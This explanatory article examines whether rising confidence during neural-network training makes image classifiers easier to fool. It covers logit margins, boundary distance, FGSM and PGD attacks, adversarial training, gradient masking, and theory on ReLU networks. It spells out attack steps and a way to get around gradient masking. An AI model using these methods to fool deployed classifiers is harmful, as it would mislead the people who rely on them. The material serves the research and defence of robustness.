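# Prediction confidence and adversarial vulnerability during neural network training

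## Confidence, decision regions and adversarial vulnerability defined

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers in use today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using labelled examples. Someone who knows the weights can usually find a change to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the network return the wrong label. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example, and adversarial vulnerability is how easy it is to find one.

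Networks usually become more confident in their predictions during training, and several studies report that they also become more vulnerable to adversarial attack. For instance, Zhang and Meng (2024) claim in *Quantum-inspired analysis of neural network vulnerabilities* that attacked images spread further from their correct class as training proceeds. Whether the confidence causes the vulnerability is much harder to establish, partly because everyday words like "sharp" and "certain" can refer to several different quantities.

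### From logits to confidence

For an input $x$ and $K$ possible classes, a classifier computes $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$. The class with the highest logit is the predicted label. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(z_k(x))}{\sum_j \exp(z_j(x))}$$

Confidence is the largest of these probabilities, $\max_k p_k(x)$. The logit margin $m(x)$ is the highest logit minus the second highest, as defined in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026). Some papers instead use the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, which makes the margin negative when the classifier is wrong. With two classes, the margin determines the confidence, which is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Confidence also depends a little on the remaining logits when there are more classes.

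Dividing every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax changes the confidence without changing the order of the classes. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) shows that the probabilities become uniform as $T$ grows without limit, and that the top class's probability approaches 1 as $T$ goes to zero.

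Standard training adjusts the weights on unmodified pictures to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy $L = -\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the true class. As *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows, the derivative of this loss with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the true class and $p_k$ for every other class. These derivatives shrink as $p_y$ approaches 1 but never reach zero. Training updates the weights after each small batch of pictures, and one full pass through the training set is an epoch. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training pictures, so with batches of 100 an epoch is 600 updates.

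As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, higher confidence can still lower this loss after a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, so confidence can keep climbing. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, *ADS-C* (2026) reports that an ordinary 56-layer network reached a median confidence above 0.99999.

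A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the observed share of correct predictions, so about 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A model can easily be accurate without being calibrated, and vice versa. The *Wonderland* textbook describes a two-class model that is underconfident because it is always right but always states 0.8. It also describes a model that always assigns 0.25 to each of four equally common classes, and so is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than chance. In practice, the common problem has been overconfidence. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class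 relative of CIFAR-10. They closed much of the gap by choosing a single temperature on held-out data after training, without changing any predicted label.

### Regions, boundaries and budgets

A picture with $n$ pixel values is a point in an $n$-dimensional space, and a classifier cuts that space into pieces. The decision region of class $k$ is the set of inputs that get label $k$. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest classes tie, so that $m(x) = 0$. The boundary distance of an input is the length of the smallest change $\delta$ that takes it there:

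$$d_p(x) = \min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that } x + \delta \text{ lies on the boundary}$$

The subscript specifies how length is measured. The $\ell_2$ norm gives straight-line distance, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm gives the largest change to any single pixel value. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) use both norms in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*. They call this distance the margin, which is easy to confuse with the logit margin, although it is measured in pixel values rather than logits. Nobody can compute the exact distance for a deep network of realistic size, so they estimate it with DeepFool, an attack designed to find very small perturbations that change the label. They also note that deep networks are fairly robust to random noise, which suggests that the boundary is close in a few directions and much further away in most.

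An attacker works within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed in a stated norm. An adversarial point is the input after an attack has moved it within that budget, whether or not the label changed. Robust accuracy, in its ideal form, is the share of test inputs that keep the correct label under every allowed change:

$$\text{RA}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i + \delta) = y_i \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\right]$$

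Here $n$ is the number of test inputs, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label, and the bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Apart from exact ties, an input meets this condition when the classifier labels it correctly and its boundary distance exceeds $\epsilon$. Robust accuracy can therefore change when either ordinary accuracy or boundary distance changes.

Exact robust accuracy is also out of reach, for much the same reason as the exact distance. Published robust accuracies are the share of inputs still classified correctly after one stated attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) stress in *RobustBench* that this share is only an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more misclassifications. Their public leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, with budgets on CIFAR-10 of 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm (eight steps of an ordinary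 8-bit pixel) and 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm. It excludes networks whose gradients are zero. Such networks show gradient masking, which means that their gradients are useless to an attack even though the decision boundary is still close, so their measured robust accuracy is too high.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker runs the network on $x$ and computes the loss for the true label. Training would now use the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights. The attacker holds the weights still and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether brightening it raises or lowers the loss. The attacker then discards the sizes, keeps the signs, and moves every pixel by the full budget:

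$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

One step is often enough, and Goodfellow and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels with an average weight size of $w$. Moving each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\epsilon w n$. No pixel moves more than $\epsilon$, but the change in the score grows with the number of pixels. They argue that neural networks, though not linear overall, behave linearly enough for this to work.

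Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, repeats the move in smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. The attacker recomputes the gradient after each step because the loss surface curves, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back within that limit. Kalita and Singh run ten steps, each a quarter of the budget. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses were similar. They took this as evidence that attacks using only gradients would rarely do much better, though they did not rule out higher-loss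 points that such attacks would miss.

Adversarial training puts such attacks inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a nested problem over the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the points it produces. Standard training uses the same formula without the inner maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a milder version, with half the loss on clean digits and half on FGSM points. It cut the network's error rate on FGSM points from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence was still 81.4% when an attack succeeded.

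The method remains among the most effective defences, but it reduces accuracy on clean images. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 networks have 27% to 64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 82% to 94% on clean images. Their clean accuracy is also lower than that of undefended networks with the same architecture.

### A worked example

Suppose a toy classifier labels 100-pixel pictures as cat, dog or truck. Each pixel adds 0.1 times its value to the cat logit, subtracts 0.1 times its value from the dog logit, and does not affect the truck logit. Each logit also includes a constant for its class. A mid-grey picture of a cat gets cat, dog and truck logits of 2, 1 and −1, respectively.

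The exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to 10.48. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.71 for cat, 0.26 for dog and 0.04 for truck (rounded). The predicted label is cat, the confidence is 0.71 and the logit margin is 1.

An attacker now applies FGSM with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.15, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. The derivative of the loss is −0.29 with respect to the cat logit and 0.26 with respect to the dog logit, so for every pixel it is $0.1 \times (-0.29) - 0.1 \times 0.26$, or about −0.055. Because this is negative, the attacker darkens every pixel by 0.15. The cat logit falls by $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.15 = 1.5$ and the dog logit rises by the same amount, so the logits become 0.5, 2.5 and −1, and the probabilities 0.12, 0.86 and 0.03. The network now predicts "dog" with confidence 0.86, up from 0.71 for "cat".

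Real attacks also produce confident mistakes. In an MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network without adversarial training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples with a budget of 0.25, at an average confidence of 97.6%. Kalita and Singh tested fourteen CIFAR-10 networks to see whether confidence distinguished clean images from PGD-attacked ones. At a budget of 2/255, the clean image had the higher confidence in only about 37% of random pairs of one clean and one attacked image, below the 50% expected by chance.

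The attacker in the toy example changed the pixels more than necessary. The cat and dog scores tie once every pixel has darkened by 0.05, which is the picture's $\ell_\infty$ boundary distance. The same change gives an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5. With the same weights and margin but 3,072 pixel values, as in a CIFAR-10 photograph, the scores would tie after a change of about 0.0016 per value, less than half of one 8-bit step.

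### Three meanings of "sharper"

Kalita and Singh prove that a label can flip only if the logit margin is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the change in the logits. A large margin therefore protects an input only to the extent that the logits change slowly around it. Steepness measures how fast they change, and is defined as the norm of the gradient of the logit margin or the loss with respect to the input. Here are four versions of the toy classifier at the same picture, with steepness given as the change in margin per unit of change in every pixel.

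| Version | Logits | Confidence | Steepness | Boundary distance ($\ell_\infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, −1 | 0.71 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 4, 2, −2 | 0.88 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Cat constant raised by 1 | 3, 1, −1 | 0.87 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Pixel weights doubled, constants reset to keep the logits | 2, 1, −1 | 0.71 | 40 | 0.025 |

Someone might call any of the last three "sharper" than the original. Lowering the temperature raises both confidence and steepness but doesn't move the boundary. Raising the constant gives nearly the same confidence and doubles the distance to the boundary. In the last row, confidence doesn't change, but the picture becomes twice as easy to attack.

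More extreme cases than the last row are possible. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small loss at a point while its logits change arbitrarily fast nearby. They prove only that such points can exist, not how often training produces them.

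The remaining meaning is higher accuracy, which depends only on the predicted labels. Changing the temperature does not affect accuracy. Training can improve accuracy while making the probabilities worse. Guo and colleagues found that during part of training, test error on CIFAR-100 fell from 29% to 27% while cross-entropy on the same test images rose.

### Three questions that look like one

The claim that "confident networks are easier to fool" can mean at least three things, and a study that supports one may be irrelevant to the others.

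Researchers follow a single network through training to see whether its confidence and vulnerability rise together. Mickisch and colleagues, for example, estimate boundary distances after every epoch. Accuracy, confidence and steepness can all change over the same epochs, so a shared trend is weak evidence about which of them matters for vulnerability.

Testing whether more confident models have lower robust accuracy requires comparing finished networks, such as the 80-odd that Croce and colleagues collected. A correlation across these models could come from a common cause. If adversarial training both lowers confidence and pushes the decision boundary away from the inputs, confidence and distance to the boundary will correlate even if neither affects the other.

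The inequality from Kalita and Singh gives some reason to expect that, in a fixed network, more confidently classified pictures are harder to attack, because the logits must move further to overcome a larger margin. But steepness can differ from picture to picture and undo this advantage.

Within one network, confidence and vulnerability can rise together over training even though the confidently classified pictures are harder to attack than the doubtful ones at every epoch. This happens if the confident pictures always lie further from the boundary, but confidence rises and all the distances shrink from each epoch to the next. To show that confidence itself causes vulnerability, an experimenter would have to change confidence while holding accuracy and the rest of the training recipe fixed.

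## What theory says about confidence and distance to the boundary

In all four versions of the toy classifier, the boundary distance is the logit margin divided by the steepness: 1/20, 2/40, 2/20 and 1/40. This formula is exact for a linear classifier and approximate for a neural network. Whether a network becomes easier to attack as its margin and confidence grow therefore depends on how its steepness changes.

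### Margin divided by steepness

For a small change $\delta$ to the input, the logit margin becomes

$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \nabla m(x) \cdot \delta$$

An attacker wants the right-hand side to reach zero with the shortest possible $\delta$. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the best direction is straight against the gradient, where each unit of length lowers the margin by $\|\nabla m\|_2$. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the best move is a sign step like FGSM's, where each unit lowers the margin by the sum of the absolute derivatives, $\|\nabla m\|_1$. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives

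$$d_2(x) \approx \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_2}, \qquad d_\infty(x) \approx \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_1}$$

With three or more classes, the class with the second-highest score doesn't always have the nearest boundary, so the attacker has to compute this ratio for every rival class and take the smallest.

The estimate can be too long or too short, because the gradient may change on the way to the boundary. A guarantee requires a Lipschitz constant, which is a number $L$ such that the margin never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. Moving the input by $r$ then lowers the margin by at most $Lr$, so

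$$d(x) \ge \frac{m(x)}{L}$$

Since $L$ must be at least as large as the steepest slope in the neighbourhood, the guaranteed distance is never longer than the estimate and is often much shorter.

### Multiplying the logits

If a two-class network has a margin of 2 and a steepness of 4 at some input, the estimated distance to the boundary is 0.5 and the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. Multiplying both logits by ten, as a temperature of 0.1 would, raises the margin to 20 and the steepness to 40. The confidence is then within about two billionths of 1, but the estimated distance is still 0.5. The true distance doesn't change either, because the two logits are equal at exactly the same inputs as before.

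Training can produce the same effect by enlarging the weights. Many of the theorems below concern two-layer ReLU networks, in which each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant and outputs zero if the result is negative. Doubling every weight and constant in such a network quadruples its output. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) note in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that the robustness of these networks depends only on the direction of the vector of all weights. If training only lengthened that vector, confidence would approach 1 and vulnerability would stay the same.

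Training also changes the direction. Suppose the margin rises from 2 to 6 while the steepness rises from 4 to 24. Confidence reaches 0.998, and the distance to the boundary halves from 0.5 to 0.25. If the steepness rose only to 6, confidence would still reach 0.998, but the distance would double from 0.5 to 1.

### The linear explanation

The $\ell_\infty$ estimate restates the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that many small changes add up. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, FGSM is the best possible attack, and with budget $\epsilon$ it lowers the margin by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. They tested this on logistic regression, a two-class linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on FGSM points with a budget of 0.25.

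A classifier becomes fragile when its weights add more to $\|w\|_1$ than to the clean margin, for instance when it relies on many pixels that each carry a little evidence. A large number of pixels isn't enough on its own, because the clean margin is also a sum over pixels and can grow with their number.

Random noise usually doesn't expose this weakness because its contributions tend to cancel. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove that near a locally flat boundary, the chance that a random change crosses it shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also trained networks on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found successful gradient attacks for a median of about 90% of test images. For each vulnerable image, they drew 2,000 random perturbations. When these were up to twice as long as the smallest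 successful attack, about 0.2% of the images changed label. When they were up to ten times as long, about 41% did.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear classifier can't keep its output constant around each training point and still give different points different outputs. A deep network can represent a function like that, but training won't necessarily find one.

### Why the loss gradient shrinks

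So far steepness has meant the gradient of the logit margin. The gradient of the loss behaves very differently. By the chain rule, using the derivatives of cross-entropy with respect to the logits,

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \ne y} p_k \left(\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y\right)$$

The probabilities in this sum add up to $1 - p_y$, so the norm of the loss gradient is at most $1-p_y$ times the largest gradient norm of any gap between the true class and a rival. With two classes, it is exactly $(1-p_y)\|\nabla m\|$. The factor $1-p_y$ goes to zero as the probability of the true class approaches 1, wherever the boundary is. Here are the four cases from above, assuming the prediction is correct.

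| Margin | Steepness of margin | Confidence | Steepness of loss | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 40 | almost 1 | 0.00000008 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 24 | 0.998 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.015 | 1 |

From the first row to the third, the loss gradient shrinks by a factor of eight, while the distance to the boundary halves. Someone who measured only the gradient would wrongly conclude that the network had become more robust.

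FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the loss gradient, so in exact arithmetic its size doesn't matter. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the rival class's probability rounds to exactly zero once the margin is much above 100. The gradient is then zero too, and the attack has no signs to use. This is one cause of gradient masking. The attacker can avoid it by dividing the logits by a large number before computing the loss, which doesn't move the boundary.

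The same factor slows down training. In *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) write out the update for a linear classifier with one training point per class. Each point contributes to the update in proportion to one minus the probability of its correct label, which is roughly $e^{-m}$ when the margin $m$ is large. The margin therefore grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-m}$, so it increases like the logarithm of the number of steps, and confidence keeps rising but ever more slowly.

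Goodfellow and colleagues show that, for logistic regression, adversarial training amounts to subtracting $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ from the margin before computing the loss. This penalizes a large $\|w\|_1$, but even this penalty starts to disappear once the predictions are confident enough despite the subtraction.

### Long training on separable data

When the training data are separable, meaning that some flat boundary puts every point on its correct side, a linear classifier can always lower its cross-entropy by making its weights larger. As it trains, its confidence on the training points approaches 1 and its weights grow without limit. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for a classifier with no constant term, gradient descent with small steps turns the weights toward the direction that maximizes the smallest $\ell_2$ distance from any training point to the boundary. A support vector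 machine solves for the same boundary directly.

The loss on a confidently classified point is about $e^{-sd}$, where $s$ is the length of the weight vector and $d$ is the point's distance from the boundary. For two points at distances 0.5 and 1, the nearer point's loss is about 2.7 times the other's when $s$ is 2, and about 22,000 times when $s$ is 20. As the weights grow, the updates come almost entirely from the nearest points, and each update turns the boundary away from them.

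In this setting, confidence and robustness can improve together, and the growth in confidence helps move the boundary to a better position. This is a counterexample to the general claim that confidence causes vulnerability, but it covers only the $\ell_2$ norm. Consider two training points $x$ and $-x$ from opposite classes, where $x$ has one pixel at 1 and a hundred at 0.1. Gradient descent weights every pixel in proportion to its value, which puts the boundary at an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.41 from each point and an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 2/11, or 0.18. A classifier that used only the first pixel would have a distance of 1 in both norms. Long training therefore gives the best possible $\ell_2$ distance here, but less than a fifth of the best possible $\ell_\infty$ distance.

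The boundary also changes far more slowly than the confidence. After $t$ steps of training a linear classifier, one minus the confidence on the points nearest the boundary is roughly proportional to $1/t$, while the gap between their distance to the boundary and the largest possible distance shrinks like $1/\ln t$. Halving that gap requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

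Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove the same rate for what may be the smallest interesting nonlinear case: a network with two ReLU neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1 on a line. The best boundary is at 0. Once both points have the right label and the loss is below 0.5, the learned boundary converges to 0. But for all but a vanishingly small set of starting weights, its distance from 0 eventually shrinks only like $1/\ln t$, multiplied by a constant that depends on those weights. They argue that larger networks are very unlikely to converge faster, which is plausible but goes beyond what they prove. If they are right, a network could reach very high confidence and training could stop long before the network gained much of the robustness it would have in the limit.

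### Directions that don't separate the classes

Practical classifiers have a constant term $b$, and Nar and colleagues show that it can invalidate the result for linear classifiers. Gradient descent treats $b$ as one more weight, attached to an extra input that is always 1. In the long run it therefore minimises $\|w\|^2 + b^2$, subject to giving every training point a margin of at least 1, even though only $\|w\|^2$ matters for the boundary distance.

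In a simple example, one training point is at (11, 1) and another, from the opposite class, is at (9, 1). The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, at a distance of 1 from each. Gradient descent instead tends towards weights of 1 and −5 with a constant of −5. This gives the required outputs of 1 and −1, but each point is only $1/\sqrt{26}$, or about 0.2, from the boundary. The second coordinate is the same for both points, so it can't distinguish them. Its weight only supplies half of the −10 offset the classifier needs, and this makes the output about five times steeper.

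Their theorem covers any separable data that share constant values $\Delta_k$ along some set of perpendicular directions. If $\gamma$ is the best possible distance and $B$ is the constant that training ends with (scaled so that the outputs of the nearest opposing points differ by 2), the distance is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\gamma^2 + B^2 \sum_k \Delta_k^2}}$$

In the example, subtracting the average of the two points from each would remove the problem. This is harder to do in a deep network, where the final linear layer receives features computed by all the earlier layers. When Nar and colleagues trained a network on a two-class CIFAR-10 task using gradient descent with momentum, these features lay in a two-dimensional subspace of an 84-dimensional space.

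Nar and colleagues' attempts at a remedy show that distance to the boundary in feature space is not a reliable guide to distance in pixels. They first applied a logistic loss to differences between the features of opposite classes, which provably gives a linear classifier the largest distance. When a neural network computed the features, this failed to produce large distances at the input. A squared loss that pulls the output gap between opposite classes towards 1 worked better. On photographs of planes and horses it gave 94.65% clean test accuracy, against 93.65% for cross-entropy, and PGD failed to find adversarial examples for most test images. But the squared loss also stops the gap from growing without limit, and Nar and colleagues think it produces less steep features. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes helped. They also expect other well-known losses to leave boundaries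 close to the data, so they blame cross-entropy more strongly in their title than their discussion supports.

Directions absent from the training data can make a network vulnerable even without a constant term. According to *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023), Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi proved that training on data confined to a low-dimensional subspace produces non-robust networks. Each update to the first layer is a combination of training inputs, so any part of the initial random weights that is perpendicular to the data remains and makes the network's output steeper. This mechanism does not involve confidence. Smaller initial weights, or a penalty on the size of the weights, improved robustness to changes in those perpendicular directions.

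### Small weights and steep networks

Vardi and colleagues show that two-layer networks can converge to fragile solutions even when the data leave plenty of room for a robust one. Their networks have a single output $f$, whose sign gives the label and whose size is the logit margin. They build on theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once gradient flow classifies every training point correctly, with a low enough loss, the weights grow without limit and their direction tends to a KKT point of the problem

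$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{such that } y_i f(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training point } i$$

The margin-maximization problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training point a margin of at least 1. A KKT point meets the first-order conditions for a solution, but *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that it may not be even a local optimum. In a linear classifier without a constant term, smaller weights mean a less steep output, so the smallest weights put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. In a network with a hidden layer, the smallest weights may not give the least steep output, so the boundary may not be as far away as possible.

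Vardi and colleagues give an example with $d$ dimensions and $d$ training points, where each point has a single non-zero coordinate equal to $\sqrt{d}$ and half the points belong to each class. They compare two networks that each have one neuron per point. Each neuron in the first network has a negative constant, so it is active only for inputs near its own point. In the second network, the constants are zero and the weights are half as large. Both networks output exactly 1 or −1 at every training point, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.73.

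The second network has smaller weights, so it does better on the minimisation problem. However, at each training point all the other neurons are about to activate, and a small step towards all the opposing points at once activates half the network. Both networks have the same confidence at the training points, but with $d$ equal to 10,000, no change shorter than 50 reaches the first network's boundary, while a change of about 1.4 reaches the second's.

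The theorem applies to every KKT point, at any network width. It assumes $m$ training points of length $\sqrt{d}$ that are nearly perpendicular to one another, with a reasonable share in each class. For such data, there is a robust network whose predicted labels flip only under a change of order $\sqrt{d}$. But in any network that gradient flow converges to, an attacker can flip the predicted label of every training point by adding or subtracting a single vector of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. These assumptions are restrictive, since raw photographs, whose pixel values are never negative, are usually far from perpendicular, and the theorem allows at most roughly as many training points as dimensions.

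Experiments suggest the limit on the number of points isn't essential. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random points until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$, which requires margins of around 60 or more. A single short vector still flipped all the points close to the minimum margin. These points made up at least 92% of the training set in every setting. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

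*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to test data and much larger training sets. The perpendicular points are replaced with $k$ clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. Gradient flow then converges to a network that classifies new examples correctly with high probability, but a single perturbation vector with length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips its predictions on nearly all of them. Fooling a robust network on the same data would require changes of order $\sqrt{d}$.

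They explain the gap intuitively by estimating the distance to the boundary as the margin divided by the steepness. In the robust network, only one neuron is active near a given example, so the output has a margin of at least 1 and a steepness of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. The trained network responds to the directions of all $k$ clusters at once, which makes it about $\sqrt{k}$ times steeper for a similar margin. With 100 clusters, its boundary is about ten times closer than the robust network's, ignoring constants.

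### Replies: changing the neurons or the labels

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that this outcome depends on the type of neuron. They raise each ReLU output to a power $p$ and rescale it, so that a neuron responds much less to inputs at a wide angle to its weights. For $K$ clusters with centres of length 1, they analyse two classifiers. One uses the average direction of each class and fails against changes slightly longer than $1/\sqrt{K}$. The other has neurons aligned with individual clusters and withstands changes of length up to about 0.7. They prove those distances, but only conjecture that ordinary ReLU training finds the first classifier and that training with $p$ of at least 3 finds the second. They support the conjecture with a partial analysis and experiments.

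Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, prove the ReLU half of the conjecture in a closely related setting. They also remove one of the main doubts about the earlier theorems, which describe only the limit of infinitely long training. They show that ordinary gradient descent from small random weights reaches the averaged solution after a finite number of steps and stays near it for a very long time. During that time the network is approximately a fixed function multiplied by a number that can change. When that number grows, confidence rises and the boundary hardly moves, as in the case of multiplied logits. The network is already fragile by then, so the rising confidence can't have caused the fragility. Their proof requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, although they saw the same averaging in an experiment with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

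Li and colleagues then change only what the labels distinguish. When the network is trained to predict the cluster instead of just the class, gradient descent provably aligns each neuron with the direction of a single cluster, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands input changes of order $\sqrt{d}$. They also trained one network on the ten CIFAR-10 classes and another on two groups of five, then tested both on the two-group task. The network trained on ten classes had higher accuracy under PGD, and a similar comparison on MNIST gave the same result. Both kinds of training use a loss that rewards ever-higher confidence, so this property of the loss can't explain the difference in robustness.

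Finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues also construct a network that predicts the cluster labels with almost no loss, and therefore with confidence close to 1, but still misclassifies inputs after changes of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. Gradient descent from small initial weights doesn't produce this network.

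## Ways of drawing decision regions and confidence during training

The theorems above cover networks simple enough to analyse. For a network trained on photographs, researchers often begin by drawing its decision regions, then redraw them at later epochs. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so a two-dimensional drawing leaves out almost all of the input space. The methods differ mainly in which inputs they show.

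Most methods turn each position on the page into an input and run the network on it. The predicted class sets the colour, and the confidence can set its intensity. When it does, boundaries appear as pale strips, because confidence is low where the two most likely classes tie.

When the low-confidence strip along a decision boundary narrows from one epoch to the next, the output has become steeper near the boundary, but the images may be as far from it as before. With two classes, confidence is below 0.9 wherever the logit margin is less than $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The strip therefore reaches 0.55 to either side of the boundary if the margin changes by 4 per unit of distance, but only 0.055 if it changes by 40. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.1 produces exactly this change without moving the boundary.

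### Planar slices

A plane through three images $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ consists of the points

$$x(a,b) = x_1 + a(x_2 - x_1) + b(x_3 - x_1)$$

The three images are at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the points between them are blends of these images. The software classifies a grid of these points. If it first makes the two axes perpendicular and gives them the same scale, distances in the plot are proportional to $\ell_2$ distances between images.

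Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, drew such planes through randomly selected images for several architectures, training each more than once from different random weights. The regions differed visibly between architectures but looked much alike across repeated runs, which suggests that slices from a single run can be representative. The exception was near the interpolation threshold, the network size at which a model can only just fit its training data, where the regions broke into many small fragments that differed from run to run.

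It matters that the plane passes through real images, because a slice through images of pure noise would usually look almost uniform, however complicated the regions are around photographs. This follows from a lemma that Somepalli and colleagues prove for a network output between 0 and 1 that changes by at most $L/\sqrt{n}$ per unit of distance, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. For an image of random pixels, the chance that the output is more than $t$ from its median shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows.

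Researchers studying attacks often use one image and a gradient instead of the three images. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10. The horizontal axis is the average loss gradient over ten slightly noisy copies of the image. The paper describes the vertical axis as random in its main text, but the formula in its methods uses the part of the ordinary gradient perpendicular to the horizontal axis. The networks classify a 41 by 41 grid of points, spaced 0.02 apart from −0.4 to 0.4 along each axis. Colour shows only the predicted label, so the pictures don't show confidence.

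An attack at the common $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 can go well beyond the plotted square. These images have 1,024 pixels, so changing every pixel by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1, while the corners of the square are only 0.57 from the image. In one example, the correct region of an adversarially trained network filled the whole square, but this doesn't show that the image would survive such an attack.

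A gradient slice can also mislead if the gradient is misleading. Yue and colleagues tested a filter modelled on the retina, placed in front of the network. With the filter, the correct region became a closed, roughly circular patch around the image, and accuracy under PGD was much higher than with other preprocessing defences. But they had computed gradients without passing them back through the filter. When they rewrote the filter to let gradients through, FGSM and PGD succeeded and the circular patch disappeared. This suggests gradient masking, meaning the earlier slices had probably followed directions that were not very useful to an attacker.

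Apart from grid errors, a boundary shown in a slice is real, and its distance from the image within the plane is at least the image's true $\ell_2$ boundary distance, but it can be much greater. If the nearest boundary is flat and at distance $d$, it appears in the slice at distance $d/c$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the shortest route to it and the plane. For a randomly oriented plane in 3,072 dimensions, $c$ is typically about $\sqrt{2/3072}$, or 0.026, so the boundary appears about 39 times further away than it is. A plane through three photographs isn't random, but nothing aligns it with the nearest boundary either.

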